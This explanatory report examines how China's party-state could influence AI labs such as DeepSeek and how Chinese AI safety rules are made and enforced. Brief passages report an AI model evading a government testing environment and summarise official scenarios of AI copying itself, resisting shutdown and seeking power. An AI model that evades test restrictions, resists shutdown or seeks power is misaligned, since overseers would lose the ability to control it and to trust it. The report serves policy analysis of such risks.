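DeepSeek became a leading model developer without state shareholders. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reports that until 2026 it had taken no outside venture capital and was funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund also started by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In June 2026 it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The state's main semiconductor fund did not lead the round, despite speculation that it would.

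State investors became more visible in the second round, which closed in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. The investors in this round hold their shares through Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists the largest contributions to the partnership from registry data. Multiplying each contributor's share of the partnership by 17.3% gives its rough indirect stake in DeepSeek.

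| Investor | Share of the partnership | Indirect share of DeepSeek | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent affiliates | 9.6% | 1.7% | Private |
| Three funds backed by the battery maker CATL | 9.6% | 1.7% | Private |
| China Mobile | 7.7% | 1.3% | State |
| An entity under Citic Securities | 7.7% | 1.3% | The broker's largest shareholder is a state group |
| Monolith Capital | 7.2% | 1.2% | Private |

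China Telecom, another state operator, also joined, but Yicai Global does not give the size of its contribution. Tencent and CATL had invested in the first round too, so their total stakes are larger than the table shows.

These shares bring little formal power. In a partnership of this kind, the limited partners supply money and the general partner makes the decisions. Liang owns 99% of the company that is the general partner of both of DeepSeek's investor partnerships, according to Nexithon Technologies' *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens* (2026). China Mobile therefore seems to have much less say at DeepSeek than at iFlytek, unless it has a private agreement with DeepSeek that the registry does not record.

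The financial interest is also modest. The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, up from the roughly 351 billion that AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) derived from a luggage maker's July disclosure. At the newer valuation, China Mobile's indirect stake is worth about 8 billion yuan. A rule that halved DeepSeek's value would cost China Mobile around 4 billion yuan, a loss unlikely to decide national policy.

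Computing power may give the state more leverage. Even after its fundraising, DeepSeek had to limit long conversations and some document reading in November because it lacked capacity. American chip controls make foreign hardware hard to get, so Chinese labs depend more on domestic suppliers and data centres, including those of the state telecoms operators. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that leading Chinese developers stay in business despite heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A government that supplies scarce computing could slow a lab by giving the capacity to someone else. It is unclear how much of DeepSeek's computing the state supplies or pays for, so outsiders cannot tell how well this would work on DeepSeek.

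### Cities that compete for AI firms

Most direct subsidies come from cities and provinces. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year for research and model training. It sets aside another 100 million to subsidise the use of models and 100 million more to apply AI in industries such as manufacturing. Guizhou, a poorer inland province with a cool climate and plentiful hydropower, has attracted Tencent and Alibaba Cloud data centres with cheap electricity and land. It also offers vouchers for computing power.

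Cheng and Lim regard this spending as a form of regulation. Beijing sets broad goals and local governments pay companies to pursue them, which reduces the need for orders. Local officials have personal reasons to take part, since their superiors judge them partly on growth and technological upgrading. A city that does well may also be named a national pilot zone, which can bring looser rules and extra money.

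The same incentives can make local officials lenient. Wuhan let Baidu run commercial driverless taxis in 2022, before China had national legislation on liability for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of the taxis in the city by 2024, when safety came under renewed scrutiny after one hit a pedestrian. In Shenzhen, Meituan began commercial trials of drone deliveries in 2021 but received formal approval from the aviation regulator only in 2023.

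These cases suggest that a national rule would be weakest where a local government had paid to attract the company it was supposed to restrain. Officials in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, would have little to gain from reporting the company for breaking such a rule. The cases involve vehicles and drones, however, and a city might treat a large language model differently. Beijing's best answer may be that only a few organisations can train frontier models, so the central authorities could deal with them directly, as they could not with every taxi and drone operator.

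### Facial recognition and unrest

The police are an important customer for Chinese AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether political control and AI innovation reinforce each other in China, using facial recognition as their case. They combined three kinds of records:

- News-based data supplied 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. These were protests, demands and threats, which the researchers matched to prefectures, the level of government below the province.
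- A finance ministry database supplied almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Among them were 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies.
- Software registrations with MIIT showed what 7,837 such companies had produced.

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have raised both, so the researchers also used the weather. When unrest was breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether it would break out in a given prefecture too, and such weather should have little other connection with police purchasing. Unrest predicted by the weather was associated with a rise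 in purchases of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, which makes it more likely that unrest caused the increase.

The technology's effect on unrest was harder to measure, because the places that bought the most of it were often the most restless. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested if weather that favoured unrest had less effect on it where the police already owned more facial recognition technology. An increase of one standard deviation in that technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and the same increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which is evidence against the explanation that well-run local governments both buy more technology and have less unrest.

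This second result is less certain than the first. The estimate for facial recognition alone is statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of the four versions in the main analysis. Police chiefs also chose how much to buy, so prefectures with a lot of the technology may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

The companies gained as well. Beraja and colleagues studied each firm's first contract with police in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Within two years, firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. They produced more commercial software as well as more government software, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers could not observe why police signed any particular contract, so they used recent unrest as a proxy for a political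 motive. They describe the new products as mostly small inventions, and do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese AI innovation or that AI is the main source of political stability.

The study is at most suggestive about frontier AI, because facial recognition is a narrow technology. A limit on training more capable general-purpose models would leave the existing cameras and software in place. The party-state would lose only what future models could add, such as the ability to read far more private messages than human censors can. That loss might be large, but evidence from the 2010s cannot show how large.

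Beraja and colleagues also suggest that a regime with a continuing need for AI can more credibly promise not to seize AI firms' property. But that need also makes a promise to restrain those firms less credible.

### Who keeps the police's data

One explanation for the rise in commercial software is that police contracts give companies access to surveillance data, which they can use to train other products. Cheng and Lim looked at what such contracts allow. Yitu, one of the national champions, sold a facial-recognition system to railway police in Nanjing. The contract required Yitu to hand over the custom source code, technical documents and development tools without keeping copies. Yitu also had to return the police's data and delete them from its own systems.

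Huawei accepted similar terms when it agreed to run cloud services for the Sichuan provincial government. It must return all information at the end of the project and destroy every copy, or pay a penalty of 30% of the contract's value. Its duty of confidentiality has no end date.

Cheng and Lim conclude that companies learn mainly by adapting products to official requirements at government expense. The companies can train models on public data, data they already own, or synthetic data, which software generates to imitate real data. DeepSeek has said it trained its models on public web data and public datasets.

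The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. Cheng and Lim describe two contracts in detail, while Beraja and colleagues counted tens of thousands but did not observe what happened to the data. A deletion clause cannot prove that a company deleted anything, and Cheng and Lim accept that informal data-sharing may happen. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts led companies to produce more commercial software than contracts with other public bodies did in the same restless places, so government money alone is unlikely to explain the gains. The difference might come from police data or from the harder technical problems that police bring.

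Either way, the party-state gets much the same benefit in better policing tools and stronger companies. Contracts like Yitu's also protect the customer, because a police force that owns the source code and the data can more easily replace its supplier. It therefore has less reason to shield that supplier from a safety rule.

### The duty to assist

Much foreign worry about Chinese technology companies concerns the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask for that help. An AI company might have to hand over users' conversations or the weights of an unpublished model.

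American officials have often said that the law requires handing over whatever the agencies want. Huawei's Chinese lawyers read it more narrowly. In an opinion that the company gave to American regulators in 2018, they argued that Chinese law gave the state no power to make an equipment maker install back doors. Defenders of the narrow reading also point out that Article 7 requires help only "in accordance with the law", and that Article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that such opinions are little help in judging what the Chinese government can do in practice.

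Clarke's argument is stronger. The narrow reading may be a fair account of the text, but a company relying on it would have to resist the security services in courts that the Party leads. The broad reading establishes a duty to help when asked, which is not evidence that anyone has asked. The law is also poorly suited to restraint, because it lets intelligence agencies obtain help from a lab but gives them no general power to stop the lab from training a model.

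The Party's charter calls for a Party organisation in any company where three or more Party members work, and company law obliges firms to provide the conditions for its activities. Under the charter, the Party committee in a state-owned enterprise discusses and decides major matters, while the Party organisation in a private company has the task of seeing that the firm follows the law and the Party's policies. A Party branch at a private lab could therefore tell managers what the leadership wants, and perhaps tell the leadership what the managers are doing, without having formal authority over the lab's training runs.

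The authorities can also restrict the people who build the models. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. A month later, The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Such limits give the state influence over a company even when it owns little of it. They also make it harder for Chinese researchers to meet foreign colleagues, including those who work on AI safety.

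### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft with wide exemptions. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

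The controls already have some effect. Until a final list comes into force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The licence for new open-source exports may prove the most important part, depending on how officials use it. If publishing a model's weights counts as an export, officials could decide whether a Chinese lab may release its next open-weight model. They could refuse a release to keep a dangerous hacking model from criminals or to keep a commercial advantage at home, and outsiders would see the same refusal in both cases.

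In either case, the controls would restrain firms without limiting training or the PLA. A government that held back its best models for strategic reasons could truthfully describe the policy as preventing misuse, so these controls are weak evidence of a wider willingness to limit AI.

### What a strict rule would cost

The leadership in Beijing probably has the least revenue at stake. State shareholders own little of the leading private companies, and many model developers lose money. Local governments have more to lose, since AI firms bring them investment and help officials win promotion.

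The party-state would lose its existing police surveillance systems only under a ban on the technology itself, and no Chinese leader has reason to propose such a ban.

Outside the military, the greatest harm from a limit on frontier AI would probably be to China's strategic position. The House committees report that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with ties that keep foreign users dependent. That plan works only if Chinese models stay good enough for foreigners to choose. A limit would damage the plan less if it also bound American labs.

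If the leadership did decide to accept these drawbacks, it could impose a restriction quickly, but it could also lift it just as quickly. Officials could refuse an export licence, withdraw subsidised computing or stop researchers from travelling. They would not need to own DeepSeek or win a shareholder vote to do so. The platform crackdown that began in 2020 showed how fast regulators can move against even the largest private companies.

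## How China's AI safety rules are made, enforced and limited

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies set the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which have bound companies since 15 August 2023. Most of what officials have written since then about more dangerous AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it, is non-binding guidance.

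### From training data to inspection

For a Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot at home, obligations start with the training data. The company must use lawful sources and respect copyright and personal information. The details are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but regulators use it when they register chatbots, so companies have good reason to follow it.

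Before collecting data from a website or dataset, the company samples it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company must not collect from that source. After collection, it samples the data again and then filters all of it. Under the standard's suggested method, an assessor manually checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

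Next the company tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of the risks that the standard lists. This test covers the model's raw output, so the company can still add filters to catch some of the remaining bad answers.

For a separate test of refusals, the company needs at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing every political question.

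The company then deals with the CAC. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but a chatbot open to millions of people would almost certainly qualify. Despite its name, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes the filing as a licence in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, because the company has to complete the process before launch. Public services that cannot influence opinion do not need one.

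The chatbot's output also needs labels. Morrison Foerster lists labelling measures that the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and a fourth agency brought into force on 1 September 2025. Some labels are visible to users, and others are in a file's metadata, where software can read them.

After the launch, the company must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material. When it finds illegal output, it must stop that output, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help.

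Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

China's written rules are demanding, and in some ways more detailed than those American chatbot companies face. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts whether regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

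### Thirty-one risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. Multiplying the number of risks in a group by that minimum gives the fewest questions the group must have.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
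| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870 questions.

The political tests are in the first group, which includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and separatism, along with terrorism, pornography and false information. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in this group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other groups have no such minimum.

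The standard's list of 31 risks does not include help with building weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. A tester could put a question about making a bomb under terrorism or danger to other people's health, but the test would record only whether the answer contained prohibited content. It would not measure how much the model could help a skilled attacker, or whether an AI agent would resist being switched off. The standard does require companies to check for backdoors, audit their code and watch for malicious inputs. Those checks protect the model from attackers but offer little protection to people it might be used against.

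Adding weapons to the list would not be enough, because a model could still pass while failing one time in ten. That rate is workable for politically unacceptable answers, which embarrass the developer but can be corrected. If a model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen that often, a determined user could get them by asking repeatedly.

The system could still be useful for frontier safety. Chinese developers already maintain banks of test questions, and officials already have a reason to ask for the results before a launch. Adding tests for dangerous capabilities, with a much stricter pass mark, would be easier than building a new system.

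### What Article 2 leaves out

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

A lab may therefore train an unreleased model far more capable than anything on the market, test it and use it internally to write code or do AI research, all without filing anything about it under these rules. If the lab later offers the model to the Chinese public, the rules on training data will apply to work it has already done, so a lab planning a release has reason to follow them from the start. But the Interim Measures do not limit the size of a training run or require any safety test before internal use. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, because a model that can hack or speed up AI research could do damage before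 any public release.

The rules also do not cover a model on a closed PLA network or one that police use only internally, because the users are not the public. The Interim Measures do not mention the armed forces, and this boundary makes a military exemption unnecessary.

The Interim Measures apply less clearly to published weights. They define a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide a service, including through a programming interface. DeepSeek's chatbot is plainly a service, but the weights it posts for download fit the definition poorly. A company that downloads the weights and opens a public chatbot in China becomes a provider itself, but a PLA unit that downloads them for its own use does not. The Measures also would not apply to a foreign company that serves only foreigners, or to a model that a Chinese lab offers abroad.

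Under GB/T 45654-2025, models that run on a user's own device need activation through an official channel, keyword filters, safety logs and regular security updates. These requirements apply to the finished product, and someone with the raw weights can run the model without any of these safeguards.

Officials may have deliberately left the status of open weights unsettled. Zhang argues that companies in China often treat official silence as permission, citing the legal structure through which Chinese internet companies raised foreign money for two decades. The structure arguably evaded the ban on foreign investment in the sector, but the government neither approved nor prohibited it. In 2019 the legislature dropped a draft provision that would have restricted it, and investors took the omission as good news. If open weights have a similar status, the labs that publish them depend on official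 tolerance, which the draft export controls of October 2026 could end.

Two older laws, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, leave military networks and military data to the Central Military Commission. The Interim Measures cite both laws as their legal basis. Newer AI rules can avoid the subject of the military as long as they, like the 2023 Measures, apply only to services for the public in China. According to the legal publisher Chambers, a December 2025 draft on AI services that imitate human personalities keeps this limit. A general law that covered AI development would have to address military laboratories in some way. The two older laws suggest that the Commission would write its own rules for these laboratories, and it would not have to publish them.

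### Loss of control enters the documents

In September 2024, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) became the first official Chinese safety framework to mention that AI might escape human control. TC260 is a committee under the CAC that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, including the chatbot standard. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

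The second version, from September 2025, added the possibility that an AI's intelligence could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" before the AI sought power. It also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily (2025). Wang's commentary, which the CAC published on its website, included humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework was meant to protect.

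The new version also addresses more immediate dangers. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it warns extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends keeping such sensitive material out of training data. For loss of control, it recommends "circuit breakers" and a one-click control for extreme situations, and calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages.

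It was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, including the chance that criminals could train malicious versions. It recommends better assessment of how flaws spread from a published model to others built on it, a much weaker remedy because it would not stop a criminal who already has the weights.

Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote both versions mainly for a domestic audience, although their official English translations could suggest an effort to impress foreigners. The second version came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, and the Chinese government presented a different AI initiative at the United Nations the following week. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had also drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling, are now in force. Ten days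 after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

This is good evidence that Chinese technical experts take loss of control seriously and that the CAC is willing to publish their concerns. It is weaker evidence about what the CAC will enforce. The standards that followed the first framework most quickly were about labels. Sheehan and Singer say that control of political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they expect that to continue. They also say that China's system for testing frontier risks lags behind that of the United States.

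In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, companies in high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face compulsory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk uses will be left to self-regulation.

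That headline overstates their legal force. The document has "Implementation Opinions" in its title, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level opinions that prepare for regulation. The compulsory standards and recalls will depend on further rules.

"Loss of control" also has a narrower meaning in the agent guidelines. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists it with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions as a risk of products such as phone assistants. An assistant that deletes the wrong files would be an example. The safety frameworks addressed the risk of an AI that competes with humanity for power. Better ways to interrupt an agent would help with both problems, but a Chinese rule against "loss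 of control" could address only the first.

| Document | Legal force | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Not covered |
| Labelling measures, 2025 | Binding | Not covered |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but used for filing | Not among the 31 risks |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Guidance | Covered, including extreme cases |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Policy guidance for later rules | Covered as a product risk |

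The same agent guidelines are also a plan for promoting AI. In the Q&A, the official presents them as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" programme, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. The CAC is therefore helping to spread a technology quickly while working out how to control it. Its safety requirements can still be sincere, since an agent that leaks data or disobeys its user will be harder to sell. But a safety measure that delayed adoption would conflict with the programme's goal, and the guidelines give officials a numerical target for adoption but none for safety.

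### The general AI law

China still has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November. The State Council added one to its legislative plan in 2023. In its 2024 plan, it intended to submit a draft to the national legislature that year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), but in its 2025 plan it committed only to promoting legislative work on AI. Chambers describes a shift during this period away from a single law and towards the existing system of separate rules.

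In 2026 the government became more ambitious about AI legislation again. In March the legislature's chairman promised more research on it but did not put a bill on the year's agenda (MLex, *China's top legislature flags AI law research*, 2026). In May the State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive legislation. The South China Morning Post noted that this was the authorities' most detailed description yet of their plans for an AI law.

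Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, made the latest promise at a press conference on 3 November. Wang said China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI (周, 2026, *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*). Companies would have to become more aware of risks, disclose them promptly, and report safety incidents and flaws. The reporting duty has a precedent in China's rules on software flaws.

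"Whole life cycle" could be the most important phrase in the announcement, because standards that covered research and training could apply to an unreleased frontier model, which the Interim Measures do not cover. But the phrase may be less significant than it seems. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a bulletin for European standards bodies, reports that the 2025 framework already had recommendations for every stage of the life cycle. Those recommendations are voluntary. Wang did not say whether the new standards would be compulsory, whether they would limit what labs may train, or whether they would apply to the PLA.

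Much of the same statement was about reducing the burden on companies. Wang promised transition periods, help with compliance and lower compliance costs. The agency will also support "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under looser rules. Officials will review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it also means that a future limit on AI development might not last long.

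Chinese legal scholars have tried to influence the law while the government prepares it. One group's draft, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024), lists promoting innovation and the healthy development of the industry ahead of regulation and national security in its aims. Another group's model law would require a licence only for activities on a "negative list" and simple registration for everything else. This could be a practical way to control frontier training if the legislature adopted it and officials put the largest training runs on the list.

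### How the 2023 rules became softer

The CAC published its first draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and took public comments until 10 May. By July the text was considerably easier on companies.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No express exclusion | Excluded |
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
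| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain it, with no deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | A warning or a limit on functions may be enough |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |

The CAC and its partner agencies dropped some legal protections for users, such as the ban on profiling, but kept the political requirements, including the demand to uphold "core socialist values." Zhang describes the result as strict control of information combined with friendly treatment of industry.

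Zhang argues that Chinese AI law works largely as a signal. Besides deterring or protecting people, which is the usual focus of Western legal theory, laws also show people what the authorities want and help them coordinate. In Zhang's view, this matters especially in China, where officials and judges have wide discretion and look to the leadership for guidance. In early 2023, after a recent crackdown had wiped out more than $1 trillion of technology companies' market value, investors did not know whether AI would be next. When seven agencies agreed on a softer text, investors could see that the supporters of growth had won the argument inside the government.

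The state's own interests help explain that outcome. Zhang notes that the state is a policymaker, investor, supplier and customer in AI as well as its regulator, and concludes that it lacks a strong commitment to strict regulation. American chip controls and the economic slump further weakened its incentive to regulate strictly. On Zhang's account, the 2023 rules gave the Chinese public very little protection.

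The comparison of the two texts supports Zhang, but the differences between them have other possible explanations. Developers could not guarantee in 2023 that a chatbot's answers would be true, and they still can't. A rule that everyone breaks gives officials an excuse to punish whichever company they dislike, so replacing it with a duty to take effective measures was an improvement under almost any view of regulation. The exclusion of research and internal use is harder to explain this way. The choice to leave AI development alone suited every state body with an interest in faster progress.

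### Companies in the drafting room

Chen and Xu (2025), in *State, society, and market*, argue that officials, companies and society produce China's AI rules together, rather than a single state imposing its will. Their case studies are child protection and content regulation. Northeastern University (2026), where Chen teaches, summarises the argument as one about commercial interests and traditional values, with companies restricting their own products partly to keep customers happy. Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* names ByteDance and DeepSeek among the companies whose self-regulation helps shape the guardrails.

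The 41 organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025 include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Companies that would have to take the standard's tests helped to write them, so they can probably pass. The individual drafters include a Zhang Linghan, apparently the legal scholar who described a failure to develop AI as the greatest threat to *anquan*.

Some of the other drafters have ties to the security state. They include a research institute of the police ministry; Beihang University, one of the "seven sons of national defence"; and Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which have both won PLA contracts. Nothing in the standard suggests that they weakened it for military reasons, and a standard for public chatbots would hardly affect their military work. But TC260 could consult people who understand military uses of AI when it decided which risks to test for.

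Chen and Xu's account is largely compatible with Zhang's. In both, companies have real influence over the rules, and Beijing does not simply dictate them. Zhang emphasises the state's wish for growth as the driver of the rules, while Chen and Xu give more weight to customers and social values. Chen and Xu's explanation is plausible for rules on children and offensive content, because parents complain and companies lose business. It is less convincing for frontier risks. Few customers will ever notice whether a lab tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons, and a lab that delays a release to run such tests may lose customers to one that does not.

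Zhang's account therefore seems the better guide to how China would treat a costly limit on frontier AI. Zhang expects the government to stay lenient until a danger is obvious and then act decisively, since a disaster would damage the Party's legitimacy, but worries that by then it may be too late. Events in 2026 have begun to test this. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment, according to the Straits Times report. In November, the planning agency promised faster legislation, along with regulatory sandboxes and transition periods. Chinese officials are paying more attention to the danger but have not yet accepted a binding limit on development in response.

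### Campaigns, agencies and courts

Chinese regulators often enforce the law in campaigns. They may supervise an industry lightly for years until the leadership decides something has gone wrong. Agencies then issue new rules, bring cases in quick succession and compete to show their loyalty. In November 2020, the payments company Ant Group had to suspend its stock market listing a day after financial regulators published draft limits on online lending. About a week later, the competition authority published draft rules for internet platforms, and agencies responsible for data, banking and education soon joined in.

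Zhang's examples of action against AI services are smaller, and they are about information:

- In April 2018 the news app Toutiao disappeared from Chinese app stores for a time because of inappropriate content. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed its recommendation algorithms, and the authorities told it to add human oversight and bring the content into line with socialist values.
- By February 2023 officials had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT.
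- In the summer of 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

Officials' reason for acting in these cases was never that a model was too capable. But the cases show that the authorities can remove an AI product from the market within days, without waiting for a new law or a court.

Enforcing a limit on AI training would require inspectors to watch data centres and unreleased models for years, whereas anyone can check that an app has been removed. Campaigns can get companies to comply quickly, but they are less suited to a rule that companies have a constant incentive to break, because officials' attention shifts when the leadership's does.

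Outside scrutiny is also limited. Developers may commission safety assessments from third parties, and Chinese standards include a role for outside researchers in testing open models. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has advocated. An assessor paid by a developer could be honest and competent but would still depend on that developer for access and future business.

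No Chinese regulator is independent of the Party, so an agency will usually enforce a rule as strictly as the leadership wants at the time. The Party also oversees the courts and expects them to follow central policy, though they often handle ordinary commercial disputes fairly. Zhang quotes a saying among Chinese lawyers that "small cases are adjudicated by law, while major cases are decided by politics".

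A dispute over a frontier model with military value would be a major case. If the leadership wanted a lab to break a published limit, the lab could not count on a court to protect it if it refused. Article 18 of the Interim Measures lets users complain if they think an AI service breaks the rules, but their complaint goes to the government departments that regulate the service.

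## How software-flaw reporting rules serve both safety and intelligence

China's planning agency promised in November 2026 that AI companies would have to report safety incidents and flaws. A similar duty has applied to ordinary software and hardware since 1 September 2021, when a regulation on "security vulnerabilities in network products" took effect. Companies have two days to tell MIIT, the industry ministry, about flaws that an attacker could exploit. Defenders need this information, but it is just as useful to the state's own hackers.

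MIIT, the CAC and the police ministry issued the regulation together. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, which Duan and Xie wrote for clients of the law firm Han Kun, explains that a supplier must check a suspected flaw immediately, fix it promptly and tell customers how to protect themselves. Fines for suppliers range from 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000). They may have risen since, because a later amendment to the Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum for some offences, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*.

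The regulation also restricts who else may learn of a flaw. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the supplier has acted, and they may not release tools for exploiting it. They may not share unpublished details with any foreign organisation or person except the supplier. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American router can therefore warn the manufacturer, but not the US government or a foreign security company.

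Lawyers and analysts disagree about who has to report. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a duty that also covers flaws in products a company merely uses. Duan and Xie say that suppliers must report flaws in their own products and that the regulation only encourages everyone else to report. The difference may be small in practice, because a researcher who tells a supplier doing business in China about a flaw triggers the supplier's duty to report it.

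### From discovery to patch

Suppose that a company selling factory-control software in China has a flaw in its product.

1. One of its engineers finds the flaw, or an outside researcher reports it. The company now has two days.
2. The company files a report with MIIT's database. SESEC lists the required contents, including the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, likely harm and reach.
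3. MIIT stores the report without publishing it. The system has separate sections for network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government use, connected vehicles and mobile apps.
4. MIIT passes the information to a police ministry centre and to CNCERT, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
5. CNCERT, which runs a database of its own, shares flaws with partner organisations so that they can protect their customers.
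6. The company releases a patch, CNCERT can publish the flaw, and customers install the patch.

An intelligence service with access to these reports could exploit the flaw starting at the fourth or fifth step, until its target installs the patch. Cary and Del Rosso cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing a nine-day gap between report and patch in 2018–19. If the supplier reported the flaw on the second day, the service would have about a week before a patch existed. It could have less time, depending on how quickly MIIT and CNCERT pass reports on, which outsiders do not know.

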